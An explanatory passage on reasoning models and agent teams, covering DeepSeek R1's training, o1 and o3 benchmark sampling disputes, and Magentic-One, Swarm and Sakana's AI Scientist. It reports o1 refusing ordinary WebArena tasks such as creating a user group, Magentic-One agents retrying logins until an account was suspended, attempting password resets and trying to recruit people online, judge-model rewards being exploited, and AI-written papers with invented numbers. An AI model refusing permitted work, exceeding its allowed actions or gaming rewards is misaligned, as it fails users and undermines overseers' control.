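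The second check was for exposure to o1. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so it might have picked up the style of reasoning from them. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1 came out. On AIME 2024, the conventionally fine-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 4.6% and 18.1%. Exposure to o1 cannot explain those gains, although the final scores were far below R1-Zero's.

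The third concerns size. In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Gains appeared only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. The later result with Qwen2-Math-7B shows that this is not a strict threshold, though that model's specialization in mathematics may have made up for its small size. At any size, the training, like STaR, needs a base model that already solves some of the problems. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the result to the mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which let the model propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In 2025, researchers disputed whether this kind of training can also add abilities that the base model lacked.

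### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. Guo and colleagues produced R1 in four stages.

1. They took a few thousand questions, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set.
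2. They ran reinforcement learning with the same rule-based rewards as before, plus a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate solutions to a much larger set of questions and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
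4. They ran reinforcement learning once more on a mixture of reasoning questions, scored by rules, and general requests, scored by two models that judged helpfulness and safety.

The third stage is close to STaR, with a far stronger generator. Guo and colleagues report that it also restarted from the base model, as STaR did after every round, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover R1, describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the second-stage model. According to the survey, DeepSeek introduced rewards from a judging model only once the reasoning was well established, because such rewards are easy to exploit. The researchers used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because in longer runs the judging model's scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

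DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. The last column of the table shows its scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges responses to everyday instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
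| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten solutions lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The training stages made R1 much better than R1-Zero at everyday requests and programming, but R1-Zero still did better on some reasoning tests. It remained ahead on GPQA Diamond and scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1's 78.8%.

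R1 was level with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 on AIME 2024, where o1 scored 79.2%. It was slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, scoring 71.5% to o1's 75.7%, and on Codeforces, where it was rated 2,029 to o1's 2,061. Guo and colleagues took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. Codeforces figures from different laboratories are also hard to compare. DeepSeek estimated its ratings from ten contests with its own test cases and gave GPT-4o a rating of 759, above 23.6% of competitors, while OpenAI had given the model a higher rating of 808 but placed it above only 11%.

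R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem, whereas the voting methods use a fixed number of samples on every question. R1 solved 61.8% of 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the chain of thought and shaped it directly in training, through the rewritten solutions, the reward for keeping to one language, and a safety reward that scored the reasoning as well as the answer. R1's habit of writing "I" when it reasons, as in "Okay, I need to", comes largely from the rewriting in the first stage. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers rather than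 human-like intelligence, and that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

### Distillation into smaller models

Guo and colleagues also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. They did no reinforcement learning on these models. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The table compares four of the distilled models with GPT-4o and R1.

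| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1,189 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1,691 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1,633 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The smallest distilled model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but its score on GPQA Diamond was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods much more readily than scientific knowledge, which a small model has less capacity to store.

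Distillation also did better than reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. When Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with R1-Zero's method for more than 10,000 steps, it reached 47.0% on AIME, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview. The distilled model of that size reached 72.6%. Distillation is a form of imitation, so this result seems to conflict with the argument that imitation is a poor way to learn long reasoning. Distillation probably worked here because R1's solutions include wrong turns and their corrections, which gave the model examples of recovery that Ross's kart-racing program never had.

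The method spread easily because DeepSeek allowed it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1's licence lets anyone train new models on its outputs, including for commercial use. A laboratory with a modest budget could therefore obtain a reasoning model without repeating the expensive step, though its model would depend on the stronger model that generated the examples.

### Whether people had to write the reasoning

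A month before R1 appeared, François Chollet argued that models of this kind needed human reasoning to learn from. Chollet had designed ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that are easy for people and had been hard for language models, and OpenAI's o3 had just done remarkably well on it. His article *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) compared o3 with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He wrote that o3 could not acquire its skill that way and was instead "reliant on expert-labeled, human-generated CoT data" (CoT stands for chain of thought). OpenAI had disclosed nothing that would settle the question, and Chollet acknowledged that he could only speculate about the details of how o3 worked.

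R1-Zero showed that a model can reach o1's level on AIME without anyone writing or labelling chains of thought for its reinforcement learning. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, accepted this within weeks, writing that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck" and judging it significantly more important than R1. The result does not show how OpenAI trained o1 or o3. OpenAI may well have used human-written reasoning, as DeepSeek did in the first stage of training R1.

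R1-Zero also depended on people in ways that AlphaZero did not. Its pretraining text was full of human mathematics, and its training questions came with answers from exams and competitions. AlphaZero needed only the rules of the game, which determine the result of every match and allow an unlimited number of new ones. A language model gets similarly reliable feedback only where a program can check the answer. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, Guo and colleagues went back to human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Chollet's comparison with AlphaZero therefore still has some force, though people must supply the problems and the means of checking them, not the reasoning.

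Chollet also conjectured that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while it answers, with another model judging which are promising. DeepSeek had tried to build this kind of search into its training and given up. Its researchers guided the search with a model that scored unfinished solutions, but a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and they could not train the scoring model well enough for the system to keep improving. R1 instead writes a single chain of thought, and any backtracking happens in the text itself. R1 matched o1 this way, so search is unnecessary for this level of performance. This is weaker evidence about o3, which ARC Prize had tested with as many as 1,024 samples per puzzle.

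## Many attempts at one problem, from o1 to o3 (September to December 2024)

R1 answers a question with one chain of thought, but many of OpenAI's headline scores for o1 and o3 came from dozens of chains, or in one case more than a thousand. Running the same model many times on one problem is the simplest form of cooperation between instances. The instances don't communicate, and a fixed rule reduces their separate answers to one. A majority vote can decide the answer, a second model can pick the most promising one, or an outside examiner can accept many submissions and count the best. How much the extra attempts helped depended heavily on the rule and the test.

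### Voting on AIME and GPQA

On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The exam had 30 problems across its two versions, so these scores correspond to about 22, 25 and 28 problems. The appendix to OpenAI's September post gives scores for three models. In each cell below, the first figure is for one attempt and the second for a vote among 64.

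| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% → 13.4% | 44.6% → 56.7% | 74.4% → 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, all questions | 50.6% → 56.1% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| Biology | 61.6% → 63.2% | 65.9% → 73.7% | 69.2% → 68.4% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% → 43.0% | 59.9% → 60.2% | 64.7% → 65.6% |
| Physics | 59.5% → 68.6% | 89.4% → 89.5% | 92.8% → 94.2% |

Voting raised o1's score by nearly nine points on AIME but by less than one on GPQA. The biology part seems to have only 19 questions, since the three voting scores there are exactly 12, 14 and 13 right answers out of 19. On that count, voting lowered o1's biology score from an average of 13.1 right answers to 13, which is too small a drop to be meaningful.

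The difference between the two tests probably comes from the kinds of mistakes o1 makes on them. Voting fails when many samples make the same error. On AIME, samples that slip at different points in a long calculation usually end on different wrong numbers, so the correct answer can still win the vote. GPQA has only three wrong options per question, and the question writers made them tempting. Science questions also often depend on a fact. If o1 has the fact wrong, most of its 64 samples will repeat the mistake, and taking more samples won't help. Its attempts at a GPQA question seem mostly to succeed or fail together, so voting adds little.

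The other columns mostly fit the same explanation. GPT-4o gained nine points in physics, where questions involve calculation and its mistakes could lead to many different wrong answers. o1 already answered nearly all of those questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. On AIME, o1-preview, which falls between the other two models, gained most. GPT-4o gained only four points, since voting cannot help with problems that the model almost never solves. These explanations are inferences, because OpenAI published averages rather than success rates for each question.

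Ranking added another ten points on AIME. The ranked run also used 1,000 samples instead of 64, but voting with earlier models had stopped improving after about 40 samples, so the scoring function probably accounts for most of the gain. It must have picked out right answers that were in the minority. Having the right answer somewhere among 1,000 samples is not hard on this exam, because 1,000 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include it 63% of the time. OpenAI did not describe how it had trained the scoring function.

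Pooled scores also made it easy to misread OpenAI's charts. The programmer Simon Willison took notes on the December announcement of o3, whose slides gave o3 96.7% and o1 83.3% on AIME, and 87.7% and 78.0% on GPQA. The o1 figures are its voting scores. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that readers often missed this. In the September charts, the solid part of each bar was a single attempt and the shaded part was a vote among 64. Comparing o3's 96.7% on AIME with o1's single-attempt 74.4% gives an improvement of 22 points, while the slide supports only 13. Lambert also reported that o3's Codeforces rating of 2,727, roughly the level of the 200 best human competitors, came from a vote among an undisclosed number of samples.

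### The coding olympiad and the value of a verifier

Programming contests are scored reliably, so they show more clearly how much the choice among attempts matters. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main annual programming competition for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems, and their programs are scored on hidden test cases. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered this model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the students, with at most 50 submissions per problem.

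For each problem, the system generated many candidate programs and picked 50 to submit. It chose them using the contest's public test cases, extra test cases written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile of contestants. OpenAI calculated that 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem and did no selection, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

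The same model wrote the programs in all three cases. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's hidden tests selected the best programs, so 362 is roughly what a perfect verifier would score with a pool of that size. If the 213 came from a similar pool, OpenAI's selection methods gained 57 of the 206 points between random and perfect selection, a little over a quarter. The model could write programs worth a gold medal but could not identify them. A working program, unlike a number between 0 and 999, is almost impossible to produce by luck, so the 362 reflects what the model could write. A programmer with a new problem and no hidden tests would still get something closer to the 213.

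Two approaches later closed that gap, and one was a better model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 reached gold on the 2024 problems within the ordinary submission limit and without the selection methods that engineers had devised for o1-ioi. The paper concludes that general reinforcement learning at larger scale beats specialized pipelines. However, o3 was tested later, whereas o1-ioi had competed live.

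The other way is better selection. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their system generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits from them in rotation. Grouping by behaviour allows something like a vote on code, because correct programs rarely have the same text but should produce the same outputs.

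### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's most expensive use of repeated sampling came in December 2024, on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's 2019 puzzle benchmark. Each task shows one to four pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two guesses at the output for a new grid. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits. Chollet wanted tasks that need no knowledge beyond what small children have about objects, shapes and symmetry.

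The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public. Another 100 are private and are used in a prize competition whose entries must run without internet access. ARC Prize set aside the last 100, the semi-private set, for commercial models, because testing those models means sending the tasks to the companies that run them.

GPT-4o had scored 5% on this set. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports a score of 18% for o1-preview, and the full o1 later reached 35% at its highest setting. An earlier estimate, which used some of the easier training tasks, put the average person at about 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition.

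At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested an unreleased version of o3, now usually called o3-preview, with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. The tokens per sample in the table are the total tokens divided by the number of samples.

| Semi-private set, 100 tasks | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
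| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computation, or about 7.4 doublings, and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. The error rate fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If another 172-fold increase halved it again, the score would reach about 94%, at nearly 10 billion tokens per puzzle. However, two scores are too few to establish a trend, and with only 100 tasks, each has a margin of error of several points.

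The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts, because o3-preview never had a price. ARC Prize estimated them by multiplying the token counts by the prices of other OpenAI models, and has revised the estimates more than once. In January 2025 it gave $20 per task for the smaller run and $3,400 for the larger. By every estimate, the smaller run cost several times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

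Longer chains of thought had raised scores more than extra samples did. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that o1 scored 20.5% at its low setting, with an average of 7,000 tokens per task, and 35% at its high setting, with 22,000. That is close to nine points per doubling of tokens. The comparison is rough because o1 is a different model and gains are easier at low scores.

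ARC Prize's report does not explain how the samples became one answer. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, who has studied ARC tasks for years, wrote that she understood the method to be a vote in which the most common grid won. Voting would explain why a thousand samples could help. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts at a puzzle produce the right grid and the rest produce wrong grids that all differ from one another. With six samples, the right grid is missing 26% of the time and appears only once another 39% of the time, so a vote can't distinguish it from the wrong ones. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 205 times and easily gets the most votes. A commenter in *o3*, an online discussion of the announcement, pointed out that the puzzles o3-preview solved only in the larger run would then be ones it usually got wrong.

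### Search or plain sampling

Chollet conjectures that o3 searches among chains of thought, which would explain the token counts differently. On this account, o3 uses tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because it explores many branches and backs out of them.

Lambert argued that the numbers can be explained without tree search. No model could write 57 million tokens in one response, but dividing by 1,024 samples gives about 55,000 tokens each, a plausible length for one long chain of thought. He added that OpenAI's employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, and that the only evidence for tree search was hearsay.

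ARC Prize's figures support Lambert's view. The run with 6 samples also used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the total grew in proportion to the number of samples, as it would if each instance worked alone. The larger run used 172 times the computation but took only about ten times as long, so many samples must have run in parallel. These figures don't rule out a search within each sample, or a scoring model that chose among the finished answers. In January 2025, ARC Prize still listed o3-preview's method as "search + sampling", and OpenAI had not published the details.

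ARC-AGI-1 rewards brute force because each task's demonstration pairs can be used to check candidate programs. Before o3, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each task, ran them on the demonstration pairs, and discarded those that failed to reproduce them. He reached 43% and found that accuracy rose by the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize has estimated that a program search with no AI could solve at least half of the benchmark, though beating it that way would take more than 100 million programs per task. It also found that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries scored 81% on the private set, compared with 55.5% for the best single entry. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weaker evidence of flexible reasoning than the benchmark was designed to provide, although o3-preview could not check its reasoning by running it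 on the demonstrations, as Greenblatt could with his programs.

### Training on the public tasks

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, which broke no rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization's technical report, says the training tasks show solvers the format and let them learn the basic concepts that the tests rely on. The semi-private tasks were different puzzles, so the model could not have recited their answers.

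The training still weakens the comparison with GPT-4o and o1, which ARC Prize had tested as general models with a standard prompt. Practice on 300 examples can teach a solver which kinds of rule the puzzle makers favour. Mitchell also objected on principle. The benchmark had appealed to her because solvers were supposed to need almost no practice in the domain, only a few demonstrations per task, and little computation. Many of the 2024 competition winners had violated all of these conditions by generating extra training puzzles and many candidate answers, and o3-preview's larger run used a very large amount of computation.

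ARC Prize said that it had not tested a version without the training and did not know how much of the score came from it. Chollet nevertheless called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the broad abilities of a person), because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The larger run left about 9% of the public evaluation tasks unsolved, including several of these easy ones.

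### The FrontierMath claim and OpenAI's access

At the same event, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. The research institute Epoch AI had introduced this benchmark of hundreds of original, unpublished problems in advanced mathematics in November 2024. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that the problems can take experts hours or days. About a quarter resemble olympiad or undergraduate problems, half are at the level of graduate examinations, and the last quarter are like early research. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest, predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least".

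OpenAI's 25% came from very high test-time compute settings. Its chart had a dark bar at about 7%, judging by eye, and a light one at 25%. If the colours meant the same as the shading in September, o3 solved about 7% of the problems with one attempt and the rest of the 25% only when many attempts were pooled. OpenAI did not say so, but pooling would suit these problems, because their answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess and wrong attempts scatter across different answers, as they do on AIME.

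The larger dispute was over who had seen the problems. When OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and in January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI was free to test any model and publish the results. It acknowledged that it should have told its contributors more, since the contract had allowed it to say that an AI company was paying.

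Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about AGI, accused OpenAI of staging the announcement to look closer to AGI than it was. He wanted to know whether the company had trained on the material even indirectly, which OpenAI had not answered when Meyer's article appeared.

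Neither Meyer nor Epoch AI reported evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But access can inflate a score even without training, because a developer that can test each trial version of a model on a benchmark may keep the versions that happen to do well. OpenAI's competitors could not do this. In December, nobody outside OpenAI had checked the 25% score.

### Testing the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and both organizations tested it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% in December. At medium, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. At high, it returned answers to only 37 tasks and solved 82% of them, but ARC Prize did not treat that as a score because the tasks that finished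 tended to be the easy ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from o3-preview. It handled images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use. It had less test-time compute, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some of the public ones from the web. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the drop in score came from losing the 1,024 samples and how much from losing the 300 training tasks.

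In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus quoted ARC Prize's Mike Knoop, who said that the attempt at the high setting had used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus was right that customers could not buy the performance shown in December. That does not make the result false, since ARC Prize had run the test itself on tasks it had not published. The 53% score, reached without the 1,024 samples, was still well above o1's 35%.

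The released version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI used 290 private problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Epoch AI suggested that the higher score OpenAI had reported might come from this difference, from more test-time compute, or from better software around the model in OpenAI's internal tests. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released version for cost and general usefulness. Candid.Technology also reported that two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini at its high setting and o4-mini, outscored o3 on the benchmark. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's own tests by September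 2025, and that GPT-5 had come closest with 24.83%.

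## Teams of agents with separate roles (late 2024 to mid-2025)

The instances in a team hold different information, unlike those in the pooled runs of o1 and o3. One may have a web page in its context, another a spreadsheet, and a third only a summary of what the others found. They send each other messages and build on what they receive. Instances in debate and mixture-of-agents had already exchanged text, but each started from the full question and could have answered it alone.

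The members of these teams were usually agents, model instances that use a tool such as a web browser, read the result, and then choose their next step. Many teams also had an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, hands out subtasks and collects the results.

Dividing a task among agents lets a system handle more text than fits into one context, but it removes the protection of voting, where one wrong instance among 64 rarely changes the result. Errors accumulate over dependent subtasks as they do over reasoning steps, so if ten subtasks each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs half of the errors at each step, this rises to about 78%. A team's value therefore depends heavily on how its members pass on and check work.

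### Magentic-One on a single question

In November 2024, Microsoft researchers released *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-documented teams of agents. It has an Orchestrator and four workers. The WebSurfer operates a browser, the FileSurfer opens documents, the Coder writes programs, and the ComputerTerminal runs them. The ComputerTerminal uses no language model, and the rest of the team ran on GPT-4o.

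One example question is which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Answering it takes web searches, geographical coordinates and some sorting. Magentic-One would handle it roughly as follows.

1. The Orchestrator writes a task ledger, a list of what the question states, what the team must look up (the birthplaces), what it must work out (the westernmost and easternmost), and educated guesses from the model's memory. One guess might be that the western city is Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born. Labelling it as a guess makes it less likely that the other agents will treat it as established.
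2. The Orchestrator adds a plan based on a description of each worker. The WebSurfer might collect the birthplaces and coordinates, and the Coder might write a program to compare them. The plan is plain text, and the agents need not follow it exactly.
3. Before every step, the Orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What instruction should that agent get?
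4. The chosen agent acts and reports back. The WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single browser action, such as a search or a click, and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, in which the expert knows what to do but has to ask someone else to do it.
5. When the progress ledger records that the request is satisfied, the Orchestrator goes over the whole transcript and writes the final answer.

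A counter tracks stalls, such as the WebSurfer repeatedly opening pages that list the presidents' home states but not their birthplaces. The counter goes up by one each time the progress ledger records a loop or a lack of progress. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator stops giving instructions, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, and revises the facts and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts, which removes the failed attempts, and start again from the new plan, while the lessons stay in the ledger. If the team reaches its limit on time or attempts, the Orchestrator gives its best guess.

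### Scores on GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena

Fourney and colleagues tested the team on three benchmarks. The presidents question comes from GAIA, a set of 465 questions that mostly require several steps and tools but have short answers that a program can compare with a key. AssistantBench has 214 questions that would each take a person several minutes to answer using real websites, such as which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. WebArena has 812 tasks on artificial but working websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for hosting code. Its scripts check the agent's answer and the state of the site, such as whether the agent has posted a comment.

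One version of the team used GPT-4o throughout, and the other used o1-preview for planning and coding. The table shows the best competing scores on the public leaderboards in October 2024. The AssistantBench scores include partial credit for answers that are nearly right.

| | GAIA (300 test questions) | AssistantBench (181 test questions) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 16.5% | 14.9% |
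| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3% | 25.3% | 32.8% |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0% | 27.7% | not reported |
| Best competing system | 40.5% | 26.4% | 57.1% |
| People | 92.0% | not reported | 78.2% |

Fourney and colleagues call Magentic-One's GAIA and AssistantBench results statistically comparable to those of the best systems, which means only that their test found no significant difference. With 300 questions, each GAIA score has a margin of error of more than five points, so the difference between Magentic-One and a competitor at 33.3% would not be significant either. On WebArena, two systems were clearly ahead of Magentic-One. The version with o1-preview has no WebArena score because o1 refused 26% of the tasks on the code-hosting site and 12% of the shop-administration tasks. The refused tasks included creating a user group with a few named members.

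WebArena also has no hidden test questions, so Fourney and colleagues made their own split. The agent team solved 35.1% of the 422 tasks used for debugging and 30.5% of the 390 set aside. The researchers interpreted the gap as at least mild overfitting, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

They suggest that a team has a fixed overhead, which is worthwhile on long tasks but adds chances for error on short ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this explanation. The version with o1-preview trailed the best competitor on easy questions, scoring 73.4% against 81%, and led slightly on medium and hard ones. On GAIA, however, the same version matched the best competitor on the easiest questions and trailed by about four points on the two harder levels, so the evidence for the overhead explanation is thin.

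The researchers ran ablations on GAIA's 165 public questions, removing one part of the system at a time. Replacing the Orchestrator with one that only picked the next speaker, with no ledgers or plan, lowered performance by 31%. Removing a worker lowered it by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop when the FileSurfer was removed. The remaining agents sometimes compensated for the missing ones. Without the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, for example, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output.

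The ledger result is good evidence that keeping a record of the plan and progress helps. The worker results are harder to interpret, because removing the FileSurfer also removes the team's means of opening files. A single agent with the same tools might have done as well. Fourney and colleagues did not test one, and they list this comparison as an open question.

They also had GPT-4o read the logs and label what went wrong. The most common label was repeating an unproductive action, such as the same failed search, and the next was finishing without checking the result. A typical task took dozens of model calls, which perhaps cost several dollars and took tens of minutes.

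The agents' persistence sometimes had side effects. When a configuration error kept them from logging in to a WebArena site, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. In a handful of cases, agents tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing a textbook's authors and, once, drafting a freedom-of-information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a person stopped them.

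WebArena scores kept rising after 2024. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a score of about 14% when the benchmark was introduced and 61.7% for a specialized system about eighteen months later.

### Swarm's handoffs

Magentic-One keeps one agent in charge throughout, while OpenAI's Swarm, a small open-source library from October 2024, passes control from one agent to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"* describes Swarm's two building blocks, routines and handoffs. A routine is a list of written instructions plus the tools needed to carry them out. OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* explains that one routine works well up to a point, but a model may start to struggle as developers add more kinds of tasks to it. The remedy is to give each job its own short routine and switch between them.

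In OpenAI's example, a customer first talks to a triage agent that finds the right department. Its tools include one function that transfers the customer to sales and another that transfers them to issues and repairs. When the customer asks for a refund, the model calls the second function. The function returns the issues-and-repairs agent, and the surrounding program replaces the current instructions and tools with that agent's. The model can then look up an item, issue a refund, or transfer the customer back to triage, but it cannot place an order.

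The program keeps the full conversation when one agent hands over to another. If a customer has just ordered a black boot and then asks for a refund without naming the item, the refund agent still has the order in its context. This avoids one source of error, since no agent has to summarize the case for the next. It also makes a Swarm team closer to one instance changing its instructions than to several instances working together. Only one agent is active at a time, and the whole history has to fit into a single context.

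OpenAI presented Swarm as a sample that developers should not use directly in production, and its guide to Swarm gives no benchmark scores. In March 2025 it released a replacement, the Agents SDK, which kept the handoffs, as Willison noted in *OpenAI Agents SDK*. OpenAI's later guide, *Orchestration and handoffs*, recommends them when a specialist should take over the conversation. When one agent should stay responsible for the reply, it recommends calling the others as tools, which is closer to Magentic-One. It also advises developers to start with a single agent whenever they can, because dividing the work among agents too early adds prompts and records to manage without necessarily improving the results.

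### The AI Scientist as a fixed pipeline

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had released a system with even less freedom in August 2024. Its AI Scientist made a series of model calls in an order its developers had fixed. It started from a small machine-learning program written by people. A language model proposed a research idea and searched for earlier work on it. A coding assistant then changed the program and ran the experiments, further calls wrote up the results as a paper, and a last set of calls reviewed the paper as a conference referee would. Sakana put the cost at less than $15 per paper. It also reported that some of the papers passed the acceptance threshold of a leading conference, based on scores from its own automated reviewer.

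Joeran Beel and two co-authors tested the system independently and published their assessment in February 2025. Coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail. The literature search classed well-known techniques as new. The papers cited a median of five works, and some contained placeholder text or invented numbers. Beel and his co-authors compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They still thought it was a considerable advance that a system could produce a complete manuscript for $6 to $15 and a few hours of human work.

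These faults show the risk of making each step depend on the one before. If the search wrongly reports that an idea is new, the experiments and the paper will be based on that mistake, and the only remaining check is another language model.

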